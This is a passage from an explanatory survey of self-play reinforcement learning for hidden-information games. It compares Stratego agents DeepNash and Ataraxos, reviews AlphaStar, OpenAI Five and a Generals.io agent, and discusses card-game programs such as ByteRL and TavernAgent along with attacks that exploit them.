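| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
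|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

Sokota and colleagues estimated the cost of DeepNash, relying partly on a DeepNash researcher's memory that training took two to three months. Some of Ataraxos's saving comes from a simulator that runs entirely on graphics processors and simulates millions of moves a second. Ataraxos also needed about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash, so better learning accounts for much of the difference.

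No one has been able to play DeepNash against Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever it required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. Both programs win nearly all their games against older programs, so those results don't show which is stronger. The best indirect comparison is their results against people. Niemeijer beat DeepNash in 2023 and lost heavily to Ataraxos in 2025. In world championship demonstrations, DeepNash's record was 19–9 and Ataraxos's was 38–2.

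### Barrage Stratego, Hanabi and dou dizhu

In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), published the day the Ataraxos paper appeared in *Nature*, the MIT researcher Gabriele Farina calls the algorithms "general purpose." Sokota and colleagues support this claim with results from three more games.

In Barrage Stratego, the eight-piece form of the game, Ataraxos played 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. Without search, it beat the fourth-ranked player 29–17 with 4 draws, the third-ranked player 36–12 with 2 draws, and the top-ranked player, Niemeijer, 26–21 with 3 draws. With search, it played Niemeijer again and won 31–14 with 5 draws, although he had seen 50 games with the same kinds of setup. The margins are smaller than in full Stratego, partly because luck affects short games more.

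Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they see everyone's cards except their own, and they give each other a limited number of hints. They try to play cards in the right order, and the maximum score is 25. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 games in which Ataraxos reached that maximum.

| Players | No search | Every player searches |
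|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.6% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 26.8% | 58.1% |

These average scores were the highest any program had reached for each number of players. But all the players in a game were copies of Ataraxos, so the results don't show how well it would cooperate with people or other programs.

In dou dizhu, one of China's most popular card games, a "landlord" plays against two "peasants," and the first player to run out of cards wins for their side. Over 10,000 deals, with the sides swapped, Ataraxos beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by an average of 0.199 points a deal, with a standard error of 0.015. With search, it beat its own network playing without search by 0.107 points. Search gained the peasants about 0.12 points and the landlord about 0.10. Sokota and colleagues suggest that search especially helps the peasants because they have to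 coordinate, but the difference is too small to be reliable given standard errors of around 0.035.

These results support the claim that the training recipe is general, though each game still needs its own networks and training settings. The rule that regularization and step size shrink together is also not followed the same way in every game. In Barrage Stratego, the move network's learning rate is constant. In Hanabi, the learning rate falls to zero, but the regularization falls by only about a fifth. The proofs are for two-player zero-sum games, so the evidence for Hanabi and dou dizhu is entirely empirical.

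Self-play also works for Stratego with mostly standard tools. Ataraxos trains with a modified form of PPO, a general-purpose method. According to MIT News in June 2026, researchers had long assumed that algorithms based on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose ones in games with hidden information.

All four games have fixed rules, a clear final result, and a simulator fast enough to generate millions of games. None has several players who pursue separate interests. Sokota and colleagues limit their broader claim to problems that people can simulate quickly and accurately. MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now* summarizes an Ars Technica article that raises the same issue for negotiations, markets and wars. The researchers answer that work on any real problem starts with a simplified model. That is fair, but the model also has to be accurate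 enough for a policy trained in it to work outside it.

### Why good play makes training noisy

The advantage estimates that Ataraxos and most other programs of this kind rely on have a weakness in games with hidden information. The standard method is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the surprises that follow a move:

A = δ₀ + λ·δ₁ + λ²·δ₂ + …

Each surprise δ is the change in the estimated value from one position to the next, plus any reward received. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later surprises count. In May 2026, Fan and Farina showed that these later surprises add noise even if the value estimates are perfect.

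In matching pennies, suppose player 1 chooses heads against an opponent who picks each side half the time. The true advantage of heads is zero, and the value is zero both before and after player 1's choice, so δ₀ = 0. Then player 2 chooses, and the result is +1 or −1. With λ = 1, GAE therefore estimates the advantage of heads as +1 in half of the games and −1 in the other half, so the estimates average to the correct value of zero, but each is off by 1.

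This noise fades in a game like chess, where players can settle on one best move as they improve, but it persists when good play has to stay random. A smaller λ reduces the noise but makes the estimates depend more on the value network's errors. Ataraxos uses a λ of 0.5 in Stratego and 0 in Barrage Stratego.

Fan and Farina's network, which values each possible reply, can remove this noise. In the example, it values one reply at +1 and the other at −1. The program compares the result with the value of the reply player 2 chose, so the surprise is zero in both cases. Fan and Farina prove that this estimator has a smaller error than GAE with perfect position values if the reply values are accurate enough.

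In medium-sized games, the method reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with carefully tuned alternatives, including magnetic mirror descent. It also beat PerfectDou at dou dizhu with the same training budget, and beat Slumbot at heads-up no-limit hold'em without using search or limiting itself to a preset list of raises.

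## StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Generals.io: long games in real time

In real-time games, unlike in Stratego, both sides act at once and the game doesn't pause while they think. StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, try to destroy a structure in the enemy base. Generals.io is a much simpler browser game in which players move armies across a grid to capture the opponent's base. In all three, fog hides the parts of the map outside the view of a player's own units or territory.

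In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2. Both used enormous computing power and help from people, with AlphaStar learning from human games and OpenAI Five from hand-designed rewards. In 2026, an agent trained on four graphics processors became the strongest Generals.io player by learning only from the results of games against itself. The question is how much of that simplicity comes from better training and how much from Generals.io being an easier game.

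### What length does to learning

A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times a game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) compares this with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. Each hero had on average between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from at each step, compared with about 35 in chess.

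Random play almost never wins a game like this. If a plan needs 20 correct choices in a row and a random player gets each one right half the time, the player will complete the plan about once in a million tries. Real plans are much longer. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. To benefit from aircraft, it would have to follow a precise sequence of instructions over thousands of steps to build them, then control them well. Its first clumsy attempts lose games, so it learns to go back to ground units.

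Even when an agent wins, the result says little about any one decision. Researchers call feedback given only for the final result a sparse reward. It gives a brilliant opening and a pointless detour the same label. Many training methods also discount later rewards, which reduces noise but can make the final result almost invisible. OpenAI measured its discounting by

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions and γ is the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. A reward that arrives H seconds later keeps about 37% of its weight. With H at 180 seconds, a win 45 minutes away keeps about three ten-millionths of its weight. With H at 840 seconds, the highest value OpenAI used, it keeps about 4%. When Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent with different values of H, it improved more with longer ones, up to the 6 to 12 minutes they tested.

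Tree search offers little help at this scale. With 8,000 actions for one hero, looking three decisions ahead produces about 500 billion continuations and covers only 0.4 seconds of play. That count leaves out the other nine heroes and everything hidden in the fog. Both sides also move at the same time without knowing what the other is choosing, so good play may have to be random even when the map is fully visible. AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the Generals.io agent all choose actions directly from a policy network, without search. Each also has some form of memory, because units that move back into the fog disappear from the current view.

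### AlphaStar: human replays and a league

AlphaStar chose from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and DeepMind didn't expect it to discover good strategies from random play. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. Further training on 16,000 games won by very strong players raised its win rate against the game's built-in Elite bot from 87% to 96% in one matchup. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked players.

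It then trained with a policy gradient on the results of its games, while a penalty kept its policy close to the one it had learned by imitating humans. In some games it also earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order of the first 20 buildings and units. Training also used a value network that received both players' observations.

DeepMind also had to deal with the cycling that appeared in the two-card bluffing game. The usual remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against an equal mixture of all its past versions, but DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that this wasn't enough to produce strong agents. An equal mixture wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats nearly every time. AlphaStar instead chose past opponent B for agent A with probability

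f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum covers every candidate opponent C. The usual choice was f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that A tends to lose to. For example, take p = 2 and three opponents that A beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. A then plays 1% of its games against the first, 28% against the second and 71% against the third.

These opponents came from a league, a pool of past and specialised agents that serve as training opponents. It had three kinds of agent, with separate agents for each of StarCraft's three races:

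- **Main agents** tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league. The other 15% were against old main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.
- **Main exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. When an exploiter was winning less than 20% of its games, it played half of them against older versions of the main agents, so that it had some wins to learn from.
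- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that no member of the league could beat.

Main exploiters joined the league after beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit. They then restarted from the imitation policy to look for another weakness. Their own strategies could be easy to beat, since their purpose was to train the main agents. Rock Paper Shotgun describes a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a defensive wall of buildings. Vinyals attributed this to reinforcement learning, especially the exploiters.

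DeepMind tested the parts of this system with ablations, experiments that remove one component to measure what it contributed. In the table, each row from the third onward adds one component to the row above. A bot that does nothing scores 0, and the game's Very Easy bot scores 418.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Training without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | 1,020 |
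| Penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| Human strategies to follow | 1,540 |
| Main exploiters | 1,693 |
| League exploiters | 1,824 |

Human data made the largest difference. Without it, the agent was weaker than the Very Easy bot. Adding the exploiters raised the agent's rating by 284 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 84% against the version without them. These tests used one map, one pairing of races and shortened training, so the gains could differ in the full system.

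The full league had 12 agents, each trained on 32 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days, and produced almost 900 saved players. AlphaStar then played anonymously on Battle.net, the official online service. Its ratings were 6,275 with the Protoss race, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. These ratings put it in the Grandmaster league with all three races and above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Roughly 180 players could have been at its level or higher.

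To make the games fairer, AlphaStar viewed the map through a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. It lost some games to people, and the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz told DeepMind that he could still spot some of its weaknesses. The final version played only 30 games with each race, against opponents who didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, so the results would not have shown how much those weaknesses mattered against a prepared opponent.

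### OpenAI Five: shaped rewards and scale

OpenAI Five learned with PPO and almost no human data. Five copies of one network with 159 million weights controlled the five heroes. OpenAI added hand-designed rewards for intermediate achievements, a technique called reward shaping, to give them more frequent feedback.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
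| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | That hero |

OpenAI adjusted these rewards in three ways. It subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that one side's gain remained the other's loss. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and earn much more late in the game. After half an hour, a barracks was therefore worth only 1.3. Finally, it shared rewards within the team according to

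r = (1 − τ) · ρ + τ · ρ̄

where ρ is what a hero earned and ρ̄ is the team's average. The value of τ rose from 0.3 to 1 during training. Each hero could first learn from its own successes and mistakes, then learn to put the team first.

Intermediate rewards mainly saved time here, although they can teach an agent to pursue the wrong goal. In a small-scale test without them, the agent still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently but needed far more games. It played the opening less well than the agent trained with intermediate rewards, but it learned to coordinate fights later in the game.

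OpenAI Five had no exploiters. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones. The run lasted ten months, with about 180 days of actual training, and used 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10¹⁵ operations a second.)

Dota 2's publisher kept revising the game during those ten months, and OpenAI kept changing the network and its inputs. The researchers avoided starting over by transferring the trained weights to a new version more than 20 times, a process they called "surgery." One transfer took place eight days before the match with the world champions. Afterwards, they trained a second agent from scratch with the final settings. Training it took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for the original, and it beat the original in more than 98% of games.

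OpenAI also simplified the game by allowing only 17 of the 117 heroes and banning items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought items, chose which abilities to improve and controlled the courier that delivers items.

With these limits, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on April 13, 2019. It then played the public for four days and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won; excluding those, its win rate was 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games against it. The public games were a better test against unusual strategies than the OG match, but four days gave people little time to find and refine an exploit.

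### Generals.io: self-play on wins and losses alone

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent for a real-time game needs human games, shaped rewards or past opponents. They trained theirs without any of these, using PPO with a bonus for keeping its policy random. Adding a penalty for moving away from the previous policy would have turned this into magnetic mirror descent, but the researchers found training stable without it.

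Generals.io is played on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, with a new turn every half second. On each turn, a player can move an army from one cell to a neighbouring one, sending half of its units or all but one. When enemy armies meet, their units cancel out one for one. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, but a scoreboard shows everyone's total land and army size. A player wins by capturing the cell that holds the opponent's "general."

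Generals.io still requires planning ahead. Each player's general produces one unit every two turns, and every ordinary cell a player owns gains a unit every 50 turns. A neutral castle also produces a unit every two turns, but capturing it uses up 40 to 50 units. The castle takes 80 to 100 turns to replace them, and the player is weaker until then.

An untrained agent rarely finds the enemy general by chance, because the two generals start at least 17 steps apart. Straka and colleagues therefore began training with the generals only 2–6 steps apart, then increased the distance to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28 steps. The agent moved to the next stage once it won 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random. This curriculum makes early wins common while still rewarding only wins.

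The network that trains is not the one that plays on the ladder. After each round of training, the program updates a running average of the network's weights:

average_new = 0.999 · average_old + 0.001 · current

This average mostly reflects the last thousand rounds. In three large training runs, Straka and colleagues played it against the current network at regular intervals. The average was weaker at first because it still contained much of the untrained network. From round 4,000 onward it was stronger in every test, by 65 Elo points on average, though the lead had fallen to 32 points by round 39,000.

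They suggest that averaging the weights preserves some of the agent's ability to beat opponents it no longer meets in self-play. If so, it serves part of a league's purpose with almost no extra computation. But averaging a network's weights is not guaranteed to converge, unlike CFR's averaging of policies.

Like Ataraxos, the agent learns only from the quarter of its moves with the largest estimated advantages. The researchers compared settings by running each one five times for 24 hours on one graphics processor.

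| Share of moves kept | Training rounds in 24 hours | Elo after 24 hours | Elo after about 4,400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9,448 | 1,991 | 1,557 |
| 50% | 6,870 | 1,956 | 1,855 |
| 75% | 5,401 | 1,898 | 1,827 |
| 100% | 4,437 | 1,748 | 1,748 |

Filtering helped mainly by making each round faster. After the same number of rounds, three of the five runs that kept 25% of the moves were well ahead of the unfiltered ones, but the other two were slow to start learning. Keeping half of the moves did almost as well over 24 hours and was more consistent.

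Shaped rewards still helped early in training. In another test, with four pairs of runs on a smaller board, an agent rewarded for having more land and a larger army led by about 150 Elo points after a day. After two days, the average lead was 93 points. Two pairs were level, but in the other two the shaped agent was still 152 and 219 points ahead. Straka and colleagues expect the gap to keep shrinking with more training, which is plausible, but these runs can't confirm it. The final agent trained on about ten times as much data.

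That agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, using a simulator that can run more than 40 million turns a second on a single graphics processor. It then played on the public ladder for two months from a laptop, taking about 0.03 seconds to choose each move. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. The table includes some games against the top two players that were played after those two months.

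| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 74% |
| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| Other programs: Human.exe | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| Other programs: zero v3 | 22 | 1 | 96% |

Mithraaaa and shimatetsu were the two highest-rated people on the ladder, and the Generals.io community regards Mithraaaa as the best player of all time. Mithraaaa also played the agent 256 times, which gave many chances to find a weakness. Some of the agent's advantage may come from speed, since it can make a considered move every half second without tiring or misclicking.

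The agent has no separate belief model, but it seems to have learned to estimate where the enemy general is. Straka and colleagues found that attention in one part of the network (a measure of which inputs that part draws on most) tends to be strongest near the hidden general. After the first contact with the enemy, but before the general was visible, attention was strongest on the correct block of nine cells 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The researchers didn't test whether the agent's moves depend on this estimate.

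### Does self-play need a league?

AlphaStar provides the best evidence for leagues. With self-play alone, its main agents rated 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 they reached when half their games were against past players. But they forgot more, winning an average of 46% of games against the past version they found hardest to beat, compared with 71% for agents trained on the mixture. An agent can forget how to beat an old strategy when none of its current opponents use it, and its rating against those opponents won't reflect the loss. Exploiters can also find weaknesses that no earlier agent has used.

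The argument against leagues is that regularization can prevent cycling with less compute, as the magnet did in the bluffing game and in Ataraxos's training. If ordinary self-play fails mainly because its policies become too predictable, a stronger incentive to stay random may be enough to fix it.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested this idea in five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. One was a version of Liar's Dice. The other four were forms of noughts and crosses and 3-by-3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million information sets. The study compared three general policy-gradient methods (PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) with four specialised ones:

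- NFSP, which learns responses to an average of past policies;
- PSRO, which builds a population by repeatedly training a new policy against the best mixture of earlier ones;
- ESCHER, which uses neural networks to approximate CFR;
- R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash.

The researchers tested 50 combinations of settings for each method in each game, with three runs of 10 million steps per combination. They then ran each of the best five combinations ten more times, for a total of 7,000 runs across all methods and games. The three general methods performed about equally well, and none of the specialised methods outperformed them, though NFSP and R-NaD came close in some cases. PSRO, the method most like a league, sometimes found an equilibrium in one Hex game but did poorly in three of the other games. ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games.

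Rudolph and colleagues think earlier studies underrated PPO partly because they used settings from single-player problems, where an agent needs less incentive to stay random. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) provide some theoretical support in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*. They prove that a policy-gradient method in self-play can approach the equilibrium of a regularized two-player zero-sum game. The guarantee applies to the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last one.

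The study has important limits, and Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question. Four of the five games are similar, and the study tested only one method from each specialised family, although PSRO alone has dozens of variants. All the methods were probably still improving after 10 million steps. Samuel Sokota, one of the researchers, had also helped develop magnetic mirror descent. The researchers acknowledge that readers should scrutinise their tuning of the rival methods, and they published every run. More importantly for StarCraft, the games last only a few moves. The study is good evidence that regularized self-play can handle hidden information, but it doesn't test whether an agent can discover a strategy that takes thousands of steps.

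Generals.io shows that an agent can reach superhuman play in a fairly long real-time game without a league. Its self-play games last about 730 turns on average. Straka and colleagues didn't compare their agent with one trained in a league on the same budget, so a league might still have helped. The earlier program zero v3, which used human games, shaped rewards and a small population of opponents, was much weaker. But it also differed in its network, simulator and amount of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the population.

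Generals.io is also much simpler than StarCraft II. Every unit is the same, and the policy chooses among at most 4,761 combinations of cell and action, compared with 10²⁶ in StarCraft II. It has no aircraft to discover and no long list of buildings that unlock other buildings. The curriculum depends on this simplicity, because moving the generals closer together shortens the game but still teaches the same basic skills. In StarCraft II, bringing the bases closer would make attacks easier to learn but wouldn't teach an agent how to build an advanced army.

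A league also addresses exploitability, which the Generals.io ladder doesn't measure. Training an exploiter against the finished agent would test this more directly than having it play more people. For StarCraft II, the ablations support using exploiters, but they date from 2019 and don't show how well self-play would do with the stronger regularization that researchers now use. The current evidence supports trying plain self-play first in a two-player game with a fast simulator, then adding exploiters to training if they keep finding weaknesses.

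### Starting from recorded positions

When a game has no natural short version, another option is to start some training games in the middle. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) takes the starting positions from recorded games. The agent doesn't copy the recorded moves, so the players in the recordings need only have reached useful situations. In StarCraft, for example, the agent could start with an air force long before it had learned to build one.

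The researchers tested this by lengthening two small card games, Kuhn poker and Goofspiel. To choose a move, the agent had to walk across a grid to the square for that move. In the hardest version, the square was 20 steps away, and the agent forfeited the game if it took more than 20 steps to reach it. The recordings came from 1,000 games played by a program that walked correctly but chose its card-game moves at random.

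In the hardest version of Goofspiel, the agent learned nothing useful from standard self-play, and its exploitability stayed at about 6 points. When training games began from recorded positions, it learned to reach the squares, and its exploitability kept falling. It did better when all games began this way than when half did, because games from the normal start usually ended in a forfeit and it learned little from them.

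This method is risky in games with hidden information. The recorded positions are all legal, but how often each one appears depends on how someone else played. Suppose that every training game of the two-card bluffing game starts just after a bet, and that the recordings come from a player 1 who bets half the time with each card. High and Low are then equally likely after a bet, so player 2 learns always to call. PIMC makes the same mistake when it samples the two cards equally often.

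Lanier and colleagues found the same problem in a small game they designed to produce it. When all training games began from recordings, exploitability stayed above 0.7, even without any walking. Their solution starts only half of the games from recordings and gives the network a signal indicating which kind of start each game had. The network can then use skills from both kinds of game while learning separate beliefs about the hidden facts. In real play, it receives the signal for a normal start. This greatly reduced the bias in the test game. Kuhn poker and Goofspiel showed little bias even without normal starts.

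The Generals.io curriculum also changes the starting positions, but its last stage uses the same minimum distance between them as the real game, so later training can correct beliefs formed at shorter distances. Lanier and colleagues have not yet tried starting from recorded positions in a full-size game such as StarCraft II. That would require recordings that include both players' hidden units and a simulator that can start from any recorded moment.

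## Hearthstone and similar games: large sets of interacting cards

Chess has six kinds of piece, while Hearthstone, a two-player online card game, had roughly 4,500 different cards by March 2024, according to *Learning to Beat ByteRL* (Haluška and Schmid, 2024). Many of these cards have their own rules. Each player starts with 30 health and a deck of 30 cards, and spends mana, a resource that grows from turn to turn, to cast spells and summon minions that fight. A player wins by reducing the opponent's health to zero.

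A card's value depends heavily on the rest of the deck. The minion Flamewaker, for example, deals two damage whenever its owner casts a spell, so it is much stronger in a deck full of low-mana spells. *Introducing the Hearthstone-AI Competition* (2019) describes how players build whole decks around such combinations. With 4,500 cards there are about ten million possible pairs, far too many for an agent to learn by trying each one often.

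Players also choose their decks, usually before the game starts. In the Standard format of Magic: The Gathering, the oldest major game of this kind, they build a deck of at least 60 cards from 4,095 options. Even without repeated cards, more than 10¹³⁴ decks are possible. Publishers also change the cards. *Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries* (2019) gives the example of Nourish, which was so strong that Hearthstone's publisher, Blizzard, raised its cost from five mana to six in December 2018. An agent trained before such a change may misjudge the card afterwards.

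### Turning cards and moves into numbers

The simplest way to represent a card is to give it its own embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training. An embedding can capture how the card works in practice, but it doesn't help with newly released cards. Attributes such as mana cost, attack and health carry over to new cards but can't describe an unusual effect. A language model can capture such effects by converting the card's rule text into numbers.

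TavernAgent, a 2026 program for the Hearthstone mode Battlegrounds, adds all three together:

x = e + A·f + B·t

Here e is the card's embedding, f is its attributes, t is the numbers that represent its rule text, and A and B are weights learned in training. Ma and Wang (2026) explain in *Build, Don't Play* that the text gives rare cards a sensible starting point. If a patch raises a card's cost, f changes immediately, but e adjusts only with more training.

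Rule text doesn't help every model. In *UrzaGPT*, Bertram (2025) tested language models on Magic drafts, in which players build decks by repeatedly taking one card from a pack and passing the rest on. GPT-4o matched the human player's choice 43% of the time when given only card names and 38% when given the full text. Each figure comes from only 100 choices, so the difference could be chance. A much smaller model, trained on a million human choices from one set of cards, reached 66%, close to the 68% of a specialised program. But new sets consist mostly of new cards, and Bertram did not test the trained model on another set.

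The list of legal moves also changes constantly. Most agents have one output for every move the game could offer and use a mask to remove the illegal ones. If z(a) is the network's score for move a, and m(a) is 1 for a legal move and 0 for an illegal one, the policy is

π(a) = m(a) · e^z(a) / Σ m(a′) · e^z(a′)

Suppose three moves score 2, 1 and 0. If all are legal, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the second is illegal, the other two get 88% and 12%.

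Splitting a move into steps reduces the number of options an agent has to consider at once. Ten cards and 15 targets make 150 combinations, but an agent that picks a card and then a target chooses among 10 options and then among 15.

### ByteRL wins two competitions

Legends of Code and Magic is a small card game that researchers designed for AI competitions. Version 1.5 generates 120 new cards before each match, and each player picks 30 of them, so agents can't memorise the cards. ByteRL, an agent from ByteDance, won both tracks of the 2022 competition. In *Mastering Strategy Card Game (Legends of Code and Magic)* (2023), Xi, Zhang and colleagues report that ByteRL won 84% of its games in version 1.5, compared with 75% for the runner-up, NeteaseOPD. ByteRL won 95% in an older version with 160 fixed cards.

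Earlier programs usually handled deck-building and battle separately. ByteRL used one network for both, so the result of each battle also trained the choice of cards. It won 65.5% of games against a baseline that built decks with an evolutionary algorithm. A version that trained the two stages in turn won 56.5% with the same computing budget.

ByteRL learned through self-play with a method called optimistic smooth fictitious play. Each new policy responds to all of the opponent's past policies, with the latest counted twice, and gets a bonus for staying random. The two-card bluffing game shows why the double counting helps. Suppose player 2 has called 20%, 40% and then 90% of the time. Bluffing beats giving up by 2 − 3c, where c is the calling rate, so its total advantage is

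1.4 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 1.5

Counting the last round twice lowers the total to 0.8. With a step size of 1, the odds of bluffing are e raised to this total, so player 1 bluffs 69% of the time instead of 82%. Player 1 reacts sooner to the change in player 2's behaviour, which damps the circling. In the exact version of the method, the current policy converges to equilibrium, so unlike CFR, the program doesn't need to keep an average of past policies.

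Xi and colleagues also tried tree search during training and gave the search access to the hidden cards. After 40 hours of training with equal computing power, the agent trained with search won 56% of games against the one trained without it, but after 144 hours it won only 51%. Search had slowed the production of training games, so they left it out, and ByteRL doesn't search when it plays either.

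*Mastering Strategy Card Game (Hearthstone) with Improved Techniques* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the April 2015 version of Hearthstone, with more than 350 cards and three of the game's heroes. A hero is the character a player controls, with its own power and some unique cards. One change, no longer discounting later rewards, raised the win rate by about seven percentage points.

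The program failed to learn how to choose a hero. It ended up either always picking the same hero or picking each of the three equally often, and the agent that always picked the hunter played well only against other hunters. The researchers had the program pick its hero at random instead.

In December 2022, the program played a Hearthstone streamer who had once ranked in the top 10 in China and was then ranked between 60th and 70th. The player had practised with the old version of the game. The program won both best-of-five matches 3–0. It would have had a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six games against an equal player, but six games against one person provide little information about its weaknesses. A version that could see part of the opponent's deck won its two matches 3–1 and 3–2.

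### Training an opponent to beat ByteRL

Haluška and Schmid looked for those weaknesses in Legends of Code and Magic. They recorded about 125,000 games that ByteRL played against itself and trained a small network to copy its battle moves. The copy won 42% of its games against ByteRL. They then trained it further with PPO, using ByteRL as the only opponent.

Training was limited to a fixed number of card pools, each with 120 generated cards, to make the task manageable. ByteRL built the decks, so the attacker's advantage had to come from the battle.

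| Card pools | Attacker's win rate against ByteRL |
|---|---|
| 32 | 90.4% |
| 128 | 80.3% |
| 512 | 73.4% |
| 1,024 | 54.2% |

The 90% win rate shows that ByteRL was highly exploitable with those 32 pools, but the attacker may have relied on details of particular cards, and the real game generates a new pool every time. The attacker won less often with more pools. This could mean that the weaknesses are specific to certain cards, or that the attacker needed longer to learn, since training stopped after at most 1,000 rounds.

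ByteRL's competition results could not have revealed this problem, because they measure only how well it played against the other programs that entered. ByteRL's designers also made it always choose its most probable move, because this won 53% of games against a version that sampled moves from the policy. This helps against an opponent who isn't looking for patterns, but it makes the program predictable. Haluška and Schmid did not test how much this predictability contributed to their attacker's success.

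Adding search may make such programs harder to exploit. Poker-style search is impractical here because a player faces about 2¹⁰¹ possible hidden states at the start of a battle. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, used determinization instead, with a network trained to imitate NeteaseOPD:

1. The program generates up to 24 promising plans for its whole turn.
2. It samples possible hands and decks for the opponent, based partly on the cards NeteaseOPD tends to pick.
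3. It tries each plan in every sample, plays out one turn for the opponent, and evaluates the result with its value network.
4. It plays the plan with the highest average value.

With the competition's limit of 200 milliseconds a move, this program won 51.35% of 10,000 battles against ByteRL. Without search, the same network won 26.8%. Rubin also found that the game has the properties that make determinization work well in skat: hidden information shrinks quickly as players use their cards, and different samples usually lead to the same winner.

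Rubin then trained attackers much as Haluška and Schmid had, with 32 decks. The attackers won 90% of games against ByteRL, but only 62% against the search program with 16 samples and 69% against the version with 64 samples. The 64-sample version had done better against ByteRL, so again the stronger program in ordinary matches was not the more resistant to attack. However, Rubin made only one attack run against each program, and the search programs knew the opponent's deck list in this test. Rubin also didn't attack the same network without search, so part of the improvement over ByteRL could come from the network. The full search program used about 0.9 gigabytes of memory, well over the competition's limit of 256 megabytes.

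### TavernAgent: opponents copied from real games

In Battlegrounds, eight players build their collections of cards during the game. Each turn, they spend gold on minions from a randomly stocked tavern and arrange up to seven of them in a line. Each line then automatically fights another player's line. The loser takes damage, and the last player left wins. The version that Ma and Wang used has 978 game objects, including minions, heroes and spells. A game lasts about 15 turns, and each player takes about 450 actions over the whole game.

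TavernAgent trained with PPO and received a reward only for its final placement. It played against seven training opponents rather than using self-play. Each turn, these opponents drew their minions from a library based on statistics from top human players and on recorded games. This shortcut suits Battlegrounds because players interact mainly through automatic fights. An opponent matters mainly for the strength of their minions on each turn, which a library can supply without simulating the opponent's decisions.

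The opponents in the library still have to resemble real ones. Ma and Wang adjusted the library turn by turn to match the opponents that TavernAgent met in live games. They then trained two copies of the same agent for equal time, one against the adjusted opponents and one against the originals. The copy trained against the adjusted opponents finished first in 27.2% of games, compared with 20.9% for the other. Both finished in the top four about 87% of the time, so the adjustment mainly helped the agent turn lower top-four finishes into first places.

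This experiment compares two libraries of opponents, and neither copy of the agent trained by self-play, so it doesn't show that calibrated opponents are better than self-play. The agent hadn't trained against the test opponents, but they were also calibrated to live games, which may have favoured the copy trained against similar ones.

Games against people are stronger evidence. TavernAgent played on the public ladder. A person pressed the keys for the actions it chose but made no decisions. Over 392 games in about two weeks, its rating rose from 6,000 to 14,007. It later reached about 15,000, which put it in the server's top 100.

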